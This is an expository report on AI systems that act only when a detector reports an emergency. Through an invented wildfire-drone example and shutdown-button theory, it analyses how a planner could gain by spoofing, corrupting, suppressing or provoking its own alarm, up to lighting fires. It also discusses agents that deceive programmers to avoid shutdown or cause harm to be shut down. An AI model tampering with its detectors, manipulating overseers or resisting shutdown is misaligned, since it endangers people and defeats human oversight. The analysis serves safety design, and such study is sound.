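# When an Emergency-Triggered AI System Gains by Tampering with Its Own Detector

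## Systems that act only when an emergency is detected

Some automated systems act only after a detector reports an emergency, such as a fire, a crash or a leak. In a *trigger-activated system*, the response objective, meaning the goal the system pursues in an emergency, applies only once a detector has reported a certain condition. The design is old, and a sprinkler head is a simple example. Such a system is harder to reason about when the responding part is an AI system that can plan, because the AI may be able to affect the detector and may score better by its own objective when the detector goes off.

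This report uses one invented example throughout. A sensor on a mast in a forest measures the concentration of smoke particles in the air. When the reading is below 150 micrograms per cubic metre, the system attached to the sensor does nothing about fires. At 150 or above, the system takes command of a fleet of drones and directs them to put the fire out.

Real equipment already comes close to this. Dryad Networks, a German company, describes such a system in *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026). An alert from a gas sensor in the forest launches an observation drone, which checks for fire with infrared and optical cameras. A second drone then drops up to 100 litres of suppressant, with no human operator involved. These are the company's claims about a product it plans to sell from 2028, and the technology is young. Mouallem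 reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that no team won the grand prize at the XPRIZE wildfire finals in Alaska in June 2026, and that Anduril Industries, a defence company that won $2.2 million there, failed to detect either of its first two test fires.

The published case for building a system that acts alone is speed. PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), a press release from the Californian utility that co-sponsored the contest, argues that wildfires now outpace human-driven systems. Dryad adds that a drone carries so little suppressant that it is little use against a fire that has grown. If the first few minutes decide the outcome, waiting for a person to approve each flight may waste them.

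Designers seldom explain why a system should stay dormant until it detects an emergency. Dropping 100 litres of liquid on a hillside is welcome during a fire but a nuisance, or worse, on any other day. Owners and neighbours will more readily accept a machine with emergency powers if it holds them for only a few hours a year, and overseers will have less to watch. The contest rules in XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* also discourage unwanted action. To win, a team had to suppress a high-risk fire somewhere in a 1,000-square-kilometre area within 10 minutes, without disturbing any decoy fires.

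All of this is sensible. It also makes everything the system is allowed to do depend on one yes-or-no event, so it matters a great deal what can cause that event.

### The parts of the system

The *condition* is the real state of the world that the detector is meant to detect, which in the example is a wildfire. The *reading* is what the detector reports, here a number of micrograms. People treat the two as the same in ordinary speech ("the alarm says there's a fire"), and most of the trouble arises when they differ. The XPRIZE decoys are one such case. A decoy really burns, so a sensor that picks it up is right about the heat or smoke, but the condition of interest, a high-risk fire, is absent. Anduril's first two test fires show the opposite failure, in which the condition was present but no reading came.

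The *trigger rule* determines whether a reading activates the system. The forest example uses the simplest possible rule, a threshold at 150, but other rules combine several measurements. The University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* profiles a student team in the same contest that trained an image model on 40,000 pictures to separate high-risk fires from decoys, and then required thermal cameras to confirm that something was burning. A rule like that is harder to satisfy by accident, but it still converts measurements into a yes or no, and a yes activates the response.

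The rule splits the future into a *quiet branch*, where the trigger has not fired, and a *response branch*, where it has. In the response branch, the system follows the response objective, which is to put the fire out, perhaps quickly or with little suppressant.

Finally, the *payoff* is the number that the system's own objective assigns to an outcome. Outcomes are usually uncertain when a planner has to choose, so it compares plans by *expected payoff*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the wildfire system scores one point for every hectare it saves. Sending every drone to the ridge at once has a 70% chance of saving 100 hectares and a 30% chance of saving only 10, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. Holding half the drones in reserve saves 60 hectares for certain, so its expected payoff is 60. A system that maximises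 expected payoff therefore sends every drone, even though there is a 30% chance that holding half in reserve would have saved more.

The system's score may not match what the forest's owners want. A summer without fires is the best outcome for them, but an objective that counts hectares saved scores it as zero. If the planner also compares plans before the alarm, the same arithmetic will rank them, including any that make the alarm more likely. The *payoff gap* is the expected payoff in the response branch minus that in the quiet branch, and its sign determines whether the ranking tends to favor plans that make the alarm more likely or less likely.

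Systems described as dormant still act before an alarm. Drones charge their batteries, software runs self-tests, recalibrates sensors and installs updates, and some designs would have drones fly patrols. A system with no actions available before the alarm could not influence its sensor, so it could not cause the first alarm by tampering. But "dormant" means only that the response objective does not yet direct the system's behaviour, and the system may still be able to affect its sensor.

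### Detectors that err and gain nothing

Most false alarms have nothing to do with payoffs. Crash detection on recent iPhones and Apple Watches is a good comparison because it has the same parts as the wildfire system and many of its mistakes are publicly documented.

Apple describes the condition as a severe car crash, meaning a frontal, side or rear-end collision, or a rollover. *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023), a story carried by the Colorado public radio station KUNC, reports that the device uses an accelerometer, a gyroscope, GPS, a barometer and a microphone. When the software classifies the readings as a severe crash, the device sounds an alarm and starts a 20-second countdown. If the owner does not cancel, the device calls emergency services and plays a recorded message with the coordinates.

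Roller coasters set off the iPhone 14's crash detection almost as soon as the phone went on sale. The emergency services director of Warren County, Ohio, counted 12 calls from iPhones on coasters at the Kings Island amusement park between September 18 and October 9, 2022, according to WCPO's *iPhone 14 calls 911 when users ride Kings Island roller coasters*. Skiing set it off more often. Over one weekend that December, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, took 71 automated crash notifications from skiers' phones and watches, and KUNC reports that none involved an emergency.

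Music festivals produced the largest but least reliable numbers of false alarms. *Download Festival mosh-pit warning after hundreds of 999 calls* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that Leicestershire Police handle about 600 emergency calls on most weekends, and nearly 700 more when the Download metal festival is on. Whittaker attributes the increase only "in part" to devices that mistook mosh-pit movement for a collision. The force's Facebook post, quoted in indy100's *Police warn festival attendees to leave smart watches at home*, attributes all of it to wearable technology. Whittaker's wording is safer, because a festival that expects some 75,000 people would generate extra calls even if nobody wore a watch. The 700 figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on false alarms than as a count of them.

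The Bonnaroo festival in Tennessee led to close to 1,000 accidental emergency calls in six days. Officials first blamed crash detection, but Apple said people had dialled from their pockets, according to Cameron's *Nearly 1,000 accidental 911 calls were made last week during Bonnaroo*. Those calls should not be counted as crash-detection false alarms unless someone shows that Apple was wrong.

The feature also detects real crashes. Two phones alerted the dispatch centre in Vail at the same moment that winter, and both owners had been in a car crash. Salaz writes in *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* that a volunteer fire department in Colorado credits automated calling with speeding its response to a rollover. The department also estimates that automated calls from phones and vehicles include about five false alarms for every real emergency.

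The phone's crash detector errs often, and Summit County's interim 911 director complained that its errors pulled essential resources away from people who needed them. But the phone has no stake in the outcome. Nothing in the feature, as Apple and the dispatchers describe it, scores a completed call above no call, and the phone has no way to get its owner onto a roller coaster. It makes mistakes when something else resembles a crash. A university information scientist told WCPO that the feature had "found the thing it was set to find", which is nearly right, except that it was set to find a crash and had found a violent jolt.

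Engineers can work on an ordinary false alarm by adding a sensor or moving a threshold, and nothing works against them, though the repair can still be slow. Summit County's sheriff said that Apple had told him an update was complete, but that his numbers had not changed. Persistent false alarms are therefore weak evidence of anything except a hard detection problem. But if a planner gains from alarms, a better threshold only changes which plan works best, and the planner can look for another.

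### Four ways to interfere with an alarm

Now suppose the wildfire system does have a stake in whether a fire is detected. It scores one point per hectare saved and nothing for a summer without fires, and it keeps some use of its drones and software between fires. It could then interfere with its own trigger in several ways. The names below are working labels, not an established taxonomy.

*Spoofing* means feeding a working detector a false input. For example, a drone on a maintenance flight releases smoke from a canister beside the mast. The sensor measures the particles correctly, and the reading passes 150 even though no forest is burning.

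*Corrupting* means changing the detector or the trigger rule so that the same conditions produce a different result. For example, during a software update the system lowers the threshold from 150 to 15. The next dusty afternoon then counts as a wildfire, although the system has done nothing to change the air.

*Provoking* means causing the condition the detector is meant to detect. For example, a drone with an overheating battery lands in dry grass and starts a fire, and the smoke reaches the sensor on the mast. The sensor detects a real fire, and neither it nor the threshold set by the designers has been altered.

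*Suppressing* means keeping the trigger from firing during a real emergency. For example, a drone might hover near a sensor while a hillside burns, so that its rotors push clean air across the sensor's inlet. A system that scores points for hectares saved has no reason to do this. One that loses a point for every litre of fire suppressant it uses might, since an alarm would commit it to a response that loses many points. Suppressing is defined by its result, while the other items in the list are defined by their methods, so a system could suppress the trigger by feeding the sensor a false input, as the drone does with clean air, or by raising the threshold to 1,500.

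Provoking a real emergency deserves the most attention because it leaves the detector accurate. An auditor who compares readings with conditions can, at least in principle, catch a spoofed or corrupted alarm, because the sensor's log contains a fire that did not happen. After a provoked alarm, the log matches the conditions. Dryad's second look with infrared cameras would probably expose a smoke canister, but it would confirm a fire that the system itself had lit. The XPRIZE decoy rule would not help either, because it tests whether a responder can tell a dangerous fire from a harmless one, and the provoked fire is dangerous. A designer who improves only the detector would block false alarms but not real fires set by the system, and could, in a bad case, push the system towards arson.

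An agent can have a motive to tamper with its detector without malice, or even a goal that mentions alarms. Theorists found the same problem when studying shutdown buttons. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, considers an agent with two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. One applies if nobody has pressed a switch, and the other applies if somebody has. If the agent expects a higher score under one of them, it has a motive to cause or prevent the press accordingly. An agent that did better after the press might build a robotic arm to push its own button or, more worryingly, manipulate its programmers into pushing it. The article sets the goal of building an agent that keeps the switch working and tries neither to cause nor to prevent its use, and describes this as an open problem.

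Arbital's article is about buttons, but its argument for the basic incentive seems to extend to emergency detectors. The incentive depends on two scores that differ and some influence over which one applies, regardless of whether a person pressing a button or a particle count switches between them. Tampering with a detector can do more direct harm, however. A robotic arm harms nobody just by pushing a button, but a system that sets a fire to trigger its own smoke sensor burns part of the forest it was meant to protect.

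The phone and the planner can have the same parts and make the same false call to the same dispatcher, but only the planner has an incentive to do so. Examining the sensor or its error rate does not reveal that incentive, because it depends on the system's objective and on what the system can reach. When does a system gain by controlling the switch?

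## How the payoffs on each side of the trigger create an incentive

A system gains by tampering with its trigger when the resulting change in the chance of activation, multiplied by the payoff gap, is worth more than the tampering costs. The condition takes only a few lines to derive. Let R be the expected payoff in the response branch, Q the expected payoff in the quiet branch, and p the probability that the trigger fires if the system leaves it alone. Leaving it alone has an expected payoff of

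pR + (1 − p)Q = Q + p(R − Q),

where R − Q is the payoff gap. Now suppose that some act of tampering changes the probability from p to p′ and costs c, whichever branch follows. Its expected payoff is Q + p′(R − Q) − c. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives

gain from tampering = (p′ − p) × (R − Q) − c.

If the gap is 5 and tampering raises the chance of activation from 10% to 50%, the system's expected payoff rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it gains overall if it loses less than 2 by tampering. If the gap is −5, it gains the same amount by lowering the chance by 40 percentage points. If the gap is zero, changing the chance of activation doesn't raise its expected payoff.

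The formula assumes that the payoff after an alarm is the same whether or not tampering caused it. If the payoffs differ, R should be the payoff after the extra alarms that tampering causes. The wildfire system will need this correction.

The same reasoning applies beyond alarms. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a blog post on the theory of shutdown buttons, illustrates it with a casino. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino raises the chance of the larger prize to 75% but cuts that prize to $90, the gambler expects $70 and should accept. If both prizes are $100, giving up money to change the odds is always a mistake. The guide stresses that these results follow from maximising expected value and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown.

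### Why a dormant system still needs a number

The wildfire system may have payoffs to compare even if its designer gives it no objective before the alarm. If it compares plans that end with the alarm triggered to plans that end without it, it needs a value for both outcomes, and any value the designer leaves out will usually act as a zero. A system whose choices before the alarm take no account of what follows it would have nothing to compare.

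Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a result of this sort for an idealised agent that maximises its total reward. If the designer assigns no reward to death, the agent values death exactly as much as a state with a reward of 0. The agent therefore avoids death as the worst possible outcome if all the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it as the best possible outcome if they lie between −1 and 0.

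*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper about building AI systems that accept correction, makes the related point that the scale of a utility function starts to matter when a designer joins it to another utility function. A utility function alone has no fixed scale, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the agent's ranking of its options unchanged.

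In the wildfire system, a response objective that scores containing a fire as 10 and failing as 0 ranks responses the same way as one that scores containment as 0 and failure as −10. The drones would fly the same routes after an alarm under either objective, so engineers who tested only the response could not tell the two designs apart. But if the system scores 0 when there is no alarm, the first objective gives it an incentive to cause alarms, while the second gives it an incentive to prevent them.

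### Two theorems about a shutdown button

In Soares and colleagues' model, an agent takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees their choice and takes a final action. If they don't press the button, the agent's ordinary objective determines its payoff. If they do, the agent gets a fixed payoff for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on. The agent knows how its first action affects the chance that they press the button.

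Their Theorem 1 proves that if the payoff for shutting down is low enough, the agent will prefer an action that makes a press less likely, such as spending time deceiving the programmers, over honest work, even though the action does worse by the ordinary objective. Theorem 2 proves that if the payoff for shutting down is high enough, the agent will prefer an action that makes a press more likely, even though it too does worse by the ordinary objective.

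The proof is the calculation above with one difference. Because the ordinary objective measures the cost, the agent bears it only if nobody presses the button. Preventing a press therefore pays when

The agent gains by manipulating the detector when (fall in the chance of a press) × (ordinary payoff left after manipulating − shutdown payoff) > (chance of no press if the agent behaves honestly) × (ordinary payoff lost by manipulating).

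Suppose that work is worth 10 to the agent if the button isn't pressed, that the chance of a press is 50%, and that manipulating the button reduces the value of the work to 9. If manipulation can cut the chance of a press to 10%, the agent gains by it whenever the shutdown payoff is below 7.75. If manipulation can instead raise the chance to 90%, the agent gains whenever the shutdown payoff is above 10.25. The agent has no incentive to manipulate the button between those two values, so the designer has some room for error. That room shrinks as manipulation takes less away from the value of the work. If the reduction is only 0.1, the safe range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the shutdown payoff must then be closer to the value of ordinary work. They go on to study compensating payoffs that keep the two branches equal, but this solution has its own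 problems.

According to the paper, the theorems should not be read as a definition of manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into making a new subsystem safe, which might make its programmers less inclined to press the button. This work takes resources and lowers the chance of a press, but it is not manipulative. Similarly, in the wildfire system, clearing dry brush and blocking the sensor's inlet both take resources and make an alarm less likely, and the formula applies to both in the same way.

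### What changes when the button becomes a detector

In the shutdown model, people decide whether to press the button, and the designers set the payoff afterwards to a constant. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise models shutdown as an "emergency stop" whose utility does not depend on the task. An emergency detector instead responds to the state of the world, so the system can set it off by changing the world. The system's payoff afterwards also depends on whether there is an emergency and how well the response goes. A single constant therefore cannot describe both a false alarm and a real one, because their payoff gaps can differ.

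Suppose that fires break out near the mast in 1% of periods (say, days) and that the sensor catches every one. The system scores 10 for containing a fire and 0 for failing to contain one or for a quiet period. The drones contain 60% of real fires, so a real fire is worth 6 on average. The system always counts its response to a false alarm as a success, because the log shows an alarm and then no fire. Spoofing, by releasing smoke beside the mast, subtracts 1 from the score. Provoking, by starting a fire in the grass, subtracts 3. Either action guarantees an alarm.

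| Plan for one period | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wait honestly | 0.01 × 6 | 0.06 |
| Spoof an alarm | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 − 1 | 8.96 |
| Provoke a fire | 6 − 3 | 3.00 |

Honest waiting earns almost no reward, because the system has something to do in only one period out of a hundred. Spoofing the detector earns 8.9 more than waiting, and provoking emergencies earns 2.94 more. The incentive to do either arises because the response objective rewards rescues while the system can influence how many rescues there are. The objective contains no obvious mistake, since a designer who wants fires put out would naturally reward the system for putting them out.

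Spoofing is the best plan with these values, but protecting the sensor can lead the system to light real fires instead of faking them. If the designer makes spoofing harder, so that the deduction for it rises from 1 to 9, its expected payoff falls to 0.96 and provoking a fire, at 3, becomes the best plan. The system switches once the deduction for spoofing exceeds 6.96.

Lowering the reward for containment deters arson more than it deters spoofing. If the reward were 2 instead of 10, a real fire would be worth 1.2 to the system, less than the 3 it would lose by provoking one. Spoofing would still earn about 0.99 per period, compared with 0.012 for waiting. The scoring also discourages fire prevention. At the original payoffs, clearing enough brush to halve the frequency of fires would reduce the system's containment reward by 0.03 per period, not counting the effort of clearing it.

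If the scale shifts so that containing a fire scores 0 and failing scores −10, each detected fire has an expected payoff of −4, because the drones still fail 40% of the time. Spoofing is now pointless, since it subtracts 1 to reach a certain payoff of 0, which the system gets in a quiet period anyway. Honest waiting has an expected payoff of 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04. If the system can block the sensor for a period, and doing so subtracts 0.03, no alarm will come even if a fire starts. The expected payoff is then −0.03, which is 0.01 higher than for honest waiting.

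A gain of 0.01 looks trivial beside the 8.9 from spoofing, and most of the difference comes from the rarity of fires. Let p be the share of periods that contain a real emergency. If an extra alarm is worth G to the system, fabricating one in advance gains

(1 − p) × G − c,

because it adds an alarm only in a period that would otherwise have been quiet. If each detected emergency loses the system L, suppressing in advance gains

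p × L − c,

because it makes a difference only when there is an emergency to hide. With p at 1% and a gap of 4 in either direction, the system would pay up to 3.96 to fabricate an alarm but only up to 0.04 to suppress one. For rare emergencies, then, the same payoff gap gives a far stronger advance incentive to cause alarms than to prevent them.

That holds only until a real emergency begins. If a drone spots flames before the smoke reaches the mast, the chance of an alarm rises from 1% to near certainty, and blocking the sensor is worth up to 4, a hundred times its value on an ordinary day. Fabrication is then worth nearly nothing, since the alarm is coming anyway. An auditor who measured the incentive to suppress on an ordinary day would find it negligible and miss how large it becomes in an emergency. Lasting sabotage is another exception. A modification that reduces the system's payoff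 by 1 and disables the sensor for 100 periods avoids an expected loss of 4, so it is worthwhile even though the benefit in any single period would not justify it.

### How common such incentives are

These calculations assume a system that maximises expected payoff. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines how much of the result holds for a wider class of agents and proves three theorems, all about shutdown buttons.

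Under the conditions of Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will reliably try to cause it. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens once the button has or has not been pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers. Its preference between two options must not depend on what else is available, and it must not care when probability moves between outcomes it likes equally. It also must not mind having tried to manipulate the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

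The proof does not seem to depend on the agent switching off after a press, so an emergency trigger could probably replace the button. The restriction on what the actions can affect is a bigger obstacle to applying the proof here. Spoofing the detector violates that restriction, because a canister of smoke is easier to "contain" than a fire. Provoking a real emergency fits the restriction better, provided that a fire the system lights is as hard to put out as any other.

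The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. The Second Theorem assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. That gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Because the agent is never indifferent between two different outcomes of the same length, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. It is therefore indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

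A wildfire system would face a simpler version of this. If all quiet periods count the same and the response objective distinguishes six grades of success, at most one of those grades can tie with quiet. But the theorem compares particular outcomes, and a planner on an ordinary day faces a mixture of them. A designer could tune that mixture so that its expected payoff matches the quiet branch. The theorem doesn't rule out such a balance, but it makes it look fragile. We want an agent to turn down every chance to spend resources on getting the shutdown button pressed or keeping it unpressed. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that an agent that behaves this way reveals incomplete preferences. Thornley mentions training agents to have such preferences as a possible solution.

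Tampering usually takes time and energy, but by the Third Theorem, this can be expected to deter an agent only if the agent is impatient. Suppose that the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is a modest degree of patience for a useful agent. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and spending tomorrow finding nothing before it shuts down. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 facts today and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts today to avoid being off tomorrow. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, but a more patient agent will also give up more to avoid shutdown.

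This trade-off may be milder for an emergency responder than for a general assistant, since fighting a fire takes hours and a planner with a short horizon could do it well. A planner would need a longer horizon to keep batteries charged for a fire that may be months away, but a fixed schedule could handle the charging instead.

Developers could try to break the assumption that the agent does not mind manipulating the button by training it to mind. This looks like the easiest assumption to break, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident of the result. Training the agent not to block people's access to the button might teach it to avoid only that, leaving it free to make threats, build a decoy button or enlist another agent. Or the aversion might be general but too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity. The worry about generality also applies to detectors,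 because a system trained never to release smoke near its sensor may not have learned to leave the sensor's threshold alone.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the same assumption from the opposite direction. He disputes using these theorems to argue that AI poses an existential risk, and he argues that the First Theorem describes what an agent wants when nobody has asked it to shut down. A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that wants good outcomes may come to favour shutdown. An agent that cares about human preferences will also not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it. On his account, the theorem supports alarm only with further assumptions about how confused the agent is, or how little it cares about what people want.

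This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorem to catastrophe, but only half of it applies to a smoke sensor. A sensor reading is not a request from anyone, so on a quiet day the wildfire system has no message to learn from, and if it releases its own smoke, the alarm that follows teaches it nothing about fires. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, since he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is bad when the alternative is catastrophe. For rare emergencies, though, the larger worry is that the system will cause the trigger to fire. His argument about caring still applies, because a system that gave real weight to its owners' wishes would treat deceiving them as a reason not to tamper. This would raise c in the formula, and a large enough c stops any tampering. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably instil that concern.

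### Making the gap positive on purpose

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose using the incentive instead of removing it. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down. It values shutdown above everything else, so the payoff gap is as large as the designer can make it. The AI is useful because what they call an "unfriendly environment" stops it from reaching the shutdown button, and people offer it access in exchange for work.

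The barrier also serves as a tripwire. Developers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break cryptographic codes. An AI that cannot hack has to earn access by doing its tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which shows the developers that it had gained the ability. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing, and that an AI that has shut down cannot keep gathering resources to make sure it succeeded.

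Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection when they discussed Theorem 2. An agent that badly wants its button pressed but cannot press it may deliberately cause harm so that its programmers will. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this could happen. They imagine an AI that people want to draw cute animals but that draws disturbing pictures to get itself turned off. They reply that the failure ends safely, because the AI shuts down and the developers see what went wrong and change the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding than working. One option is a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power too low for further manipulation but does not yet give it what it wants. They say the objection would be decisive only if a critic showed that no effective unfriendly environment is possible.

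That is a demanding standard for the critic to meet, and the reply works best when the harm is small. If an AI shows people disturbing pictures, a second attempt is still possible, but if it had to hurt somebody to get attention, the damage would be done before anyone pressed the button. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the proposal further and is more cautious about it. In his version, the AI's primary goal is to shut down, and useful work is a secondary goal for when it finds it cannot. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button lies just outside it, so an AI approaching a dangerous level of ability can reach the button easily. Conitzer worries that an AI might shut itself down destructively (his example is "blowing up the world") or waste its time on escape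 attempts, though he thinks designers could make giving up the better choice after a short while.

Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. First, for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one. Third, that AI breaks out and presses the button at once. Fourth, the developers then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last depends on people, not on the AI.

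The proposal relies on the trigger leading to a harmless state. Shutdown takes away the AI's ability to act, so once a trick gets the button pressed, the AI can't try another. An emergency trigger adds to that ability by giving the wildfire system a fleet of drones. After the response ends and the sensor resets, the system has as much to gain from spoofing the next alarm as it did from the last one.

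## Tracing the routes to an alarm in a causal diagram

The formula for the gain from tampering does not distinguish between clearing dry brush and blocking the sensor's inlet. A designer who wants to allow the first but forbid the second has to know through what steps each act affects the alarm. Causal influence diagrams can show those steps.

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes, which stand for variables, joined by arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine-learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the goal of making the person fitter. The recommendation is a *decision node*. Fitness is the *payoff node* (the papers call it a utility node), and the system tries to maximize its expected value. The other variables, physical activity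 and the step count on the person's fitness tracker, are *chance nodes*. Activity has arrows to both fitness and the step count because it affects both, and the recommendation also has an arrow to fitness.

One more arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation. Unlike the earlier arrows, an arrow into a decision is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The system sees the step count but not the activity behind it, so activity has no link to the decision. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call such a variable *latent* in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which uses the same diagrams to study whether AI systems report what they believe.

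The arrows in a causal diagram may not form a loop. The diagram shows only which things can affect which, so working out an expected payoff also requires probabilities.

### The wildfire system as a diagram

The wildfire system's diagram needs one decision node, for what the system does with its drones and software on a quiet day. After an alarm the drones follow a fixed procedure, so their response doesn't yet need its own decision node.

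The chance nodes are the weather, fire, smoke at the sensor's inlet, the sensor's settings, the reading, the threshold and the alarm. Weather has an arrow to fire, fire to smoke, and smoke to the reading. The sensor's settings also have an arrow to the reading, because changing them changes the reading for the same air. The reading and the threshold have arrows to the alarm, and the alarm has one to the payoff. Fire also has a direct arrow to the payoff, because containing a real fire is harder than responding to a false alarm. An information link runs from the weather to the decision, because the system receives the forecast.

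The remaining five arrows start at the decision. One goes directly to the payoff and represents how much the system's action itself lowers it. The other four go to fire, smoke, the sensor's settings and the threshold, and each begins a route to the alarm.

| Route | Example | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking | A hot battery lands in dry grass | action → fire → smoke → reading → alarm → payoff |
| Spoofing | A drone opens a smoke canister beside the mast | action → smoke → reading → alarm → payoff |
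| Changing the sensor | A recalibration adds 150 to every reading | action → sensor settings → reading → alarm → payoff |
| Changing the trigger rule | An update lowers the threshold to 15 | action → threshold → alarm → payoff |

Suppressing an alarm uses the same paths as triggering one, because an arrow shows that one thing affects another but not whether the effect is an increase or a decrease. Blowing clean air across the inlet uses the spoofing path, and raising the threshold uses the last path.

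### When a path creates an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have a reason to control a variable. Take an agent that follows its best policy, and pick a variable X. Now imagine that X takes the value it would have had if the agent had decided differently, while the agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. If the expected payoff changes, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

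E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total payoff and X_d is the value X would have had under some other decision d. Both expectations take as given whatever the agent knows when it decides.

In the earlier example, the system's best plan was spoofing, with an expected payoff of 8.96 per period. To apply the test, suppose the system opens its canister but the air at the inlet stays as it would have been had the system waited. Alarms then come only with real fires, which add an average of 0.06 per period to the payoff, and opening the canister still subtracts 1. The expected payoff falls from 8.96 to −0.94, so the system has a control incentive on the smoke.

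Suppose the system opens its canister as before, but a fire burns as it would have if the system had provoked one. A real fire is worth only 6, and opening the canister still subtracts 1, so the system gets 5 instead of 8.96. Because its payoff changes, the system has an incentive to control fire under the definition, even though a fire would leave it worse off. A control incentive means that the agent can affect a variable that matters to it, but doesn't show which way the agent will push that variable.

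Finding where such incentives are possible doesn't require this arithmetic. Everitt and Carey's paper proves that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to a payoff node. The "only if" half of the proof is close to common sense. If no chain leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no chain leads from X to a payoff, changing X doesn't affect any payoff. In both cases the two expectations are equal.

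The other half needs an example for every possible path, and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build one. Every variable is either 0 or 1. Each variable on the path takes the value of the one before it, and every variable off the path stays at 0. The payoff then equals the decision, so the agent's best choice is 1. If X instead had the value it takes when the agent chooses 0, the payoff would drop to 0. Any diagram with such a path is therefore compatible with at least one set of numbers that produces the incentive.

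### Deleting the arrows one at a time

All four routes in the table pass this test, so the diagram permits all four incentives. To see what a safeguard would achieve, a designer can delete the arrow it blocks from the diagram.

The owners could delete the arrow from the action to the threshold by letting only a technician with a physical key change the trigger rule. The threshold would then no longer lie on any path from the decision to the payoff, so the incentive to control it would disappear. The other three routes would remain. Deleting the arrow from the action to the sensor's settings would likewise remove the incentive to control the sensor.

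The owners can delete the arrow from the action to the smoke by keeping drones well away from the mast. This removes the spoofing path, but the system still has an incentive to control smoke at the inlet, because the path from fire also passes through it. The criterion identifies which variables the system has an incentive to control, not how it would control them, so an auditor who learns only that the system has a control incentive on smoke can't tell whether to expect it to release smoke from a canister or start a forest fire.

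With those three arrows gone, provoking is the only route left, and it is the hardest to cut. The detector needs the arrows from fire to smoke, from smoke to the reading and from the reading to the alarm, so only the first arrow, from the action to fire, can be deleted. Grounding the drones between alarms would nearly delete it, though a charging battery can still start a fire. It would also stop the system from clearing brush, which works through the same arrow. So the diagram separates clearing brush from blocking the inlet, which the formula could not do, but it does not separate clearing brush from arson.

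A designer can also remove the arrow from the alarm to the payoff. The system would then have no incentive to control the smoke, the sensor or the threshold, since they affect the payoff only through the alarm. It would still have an incentive to control the fire, which has its own arrow to the payoff. But the drones work after an alarm, and if the payoff didn't depend on what happened then, the system would have no reason to do that work well. Some of the trigger designs proposed for this problem try to remove the link while keeping the response useful.

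Cutting at the payoff end is easier in other settings. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. Because an emotional user may be easier to predict, the algorithm may do better by choosing posts that stir strong feelings. The designers can't stop posts from affecting people, but they can score the algorithm on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the payoff.

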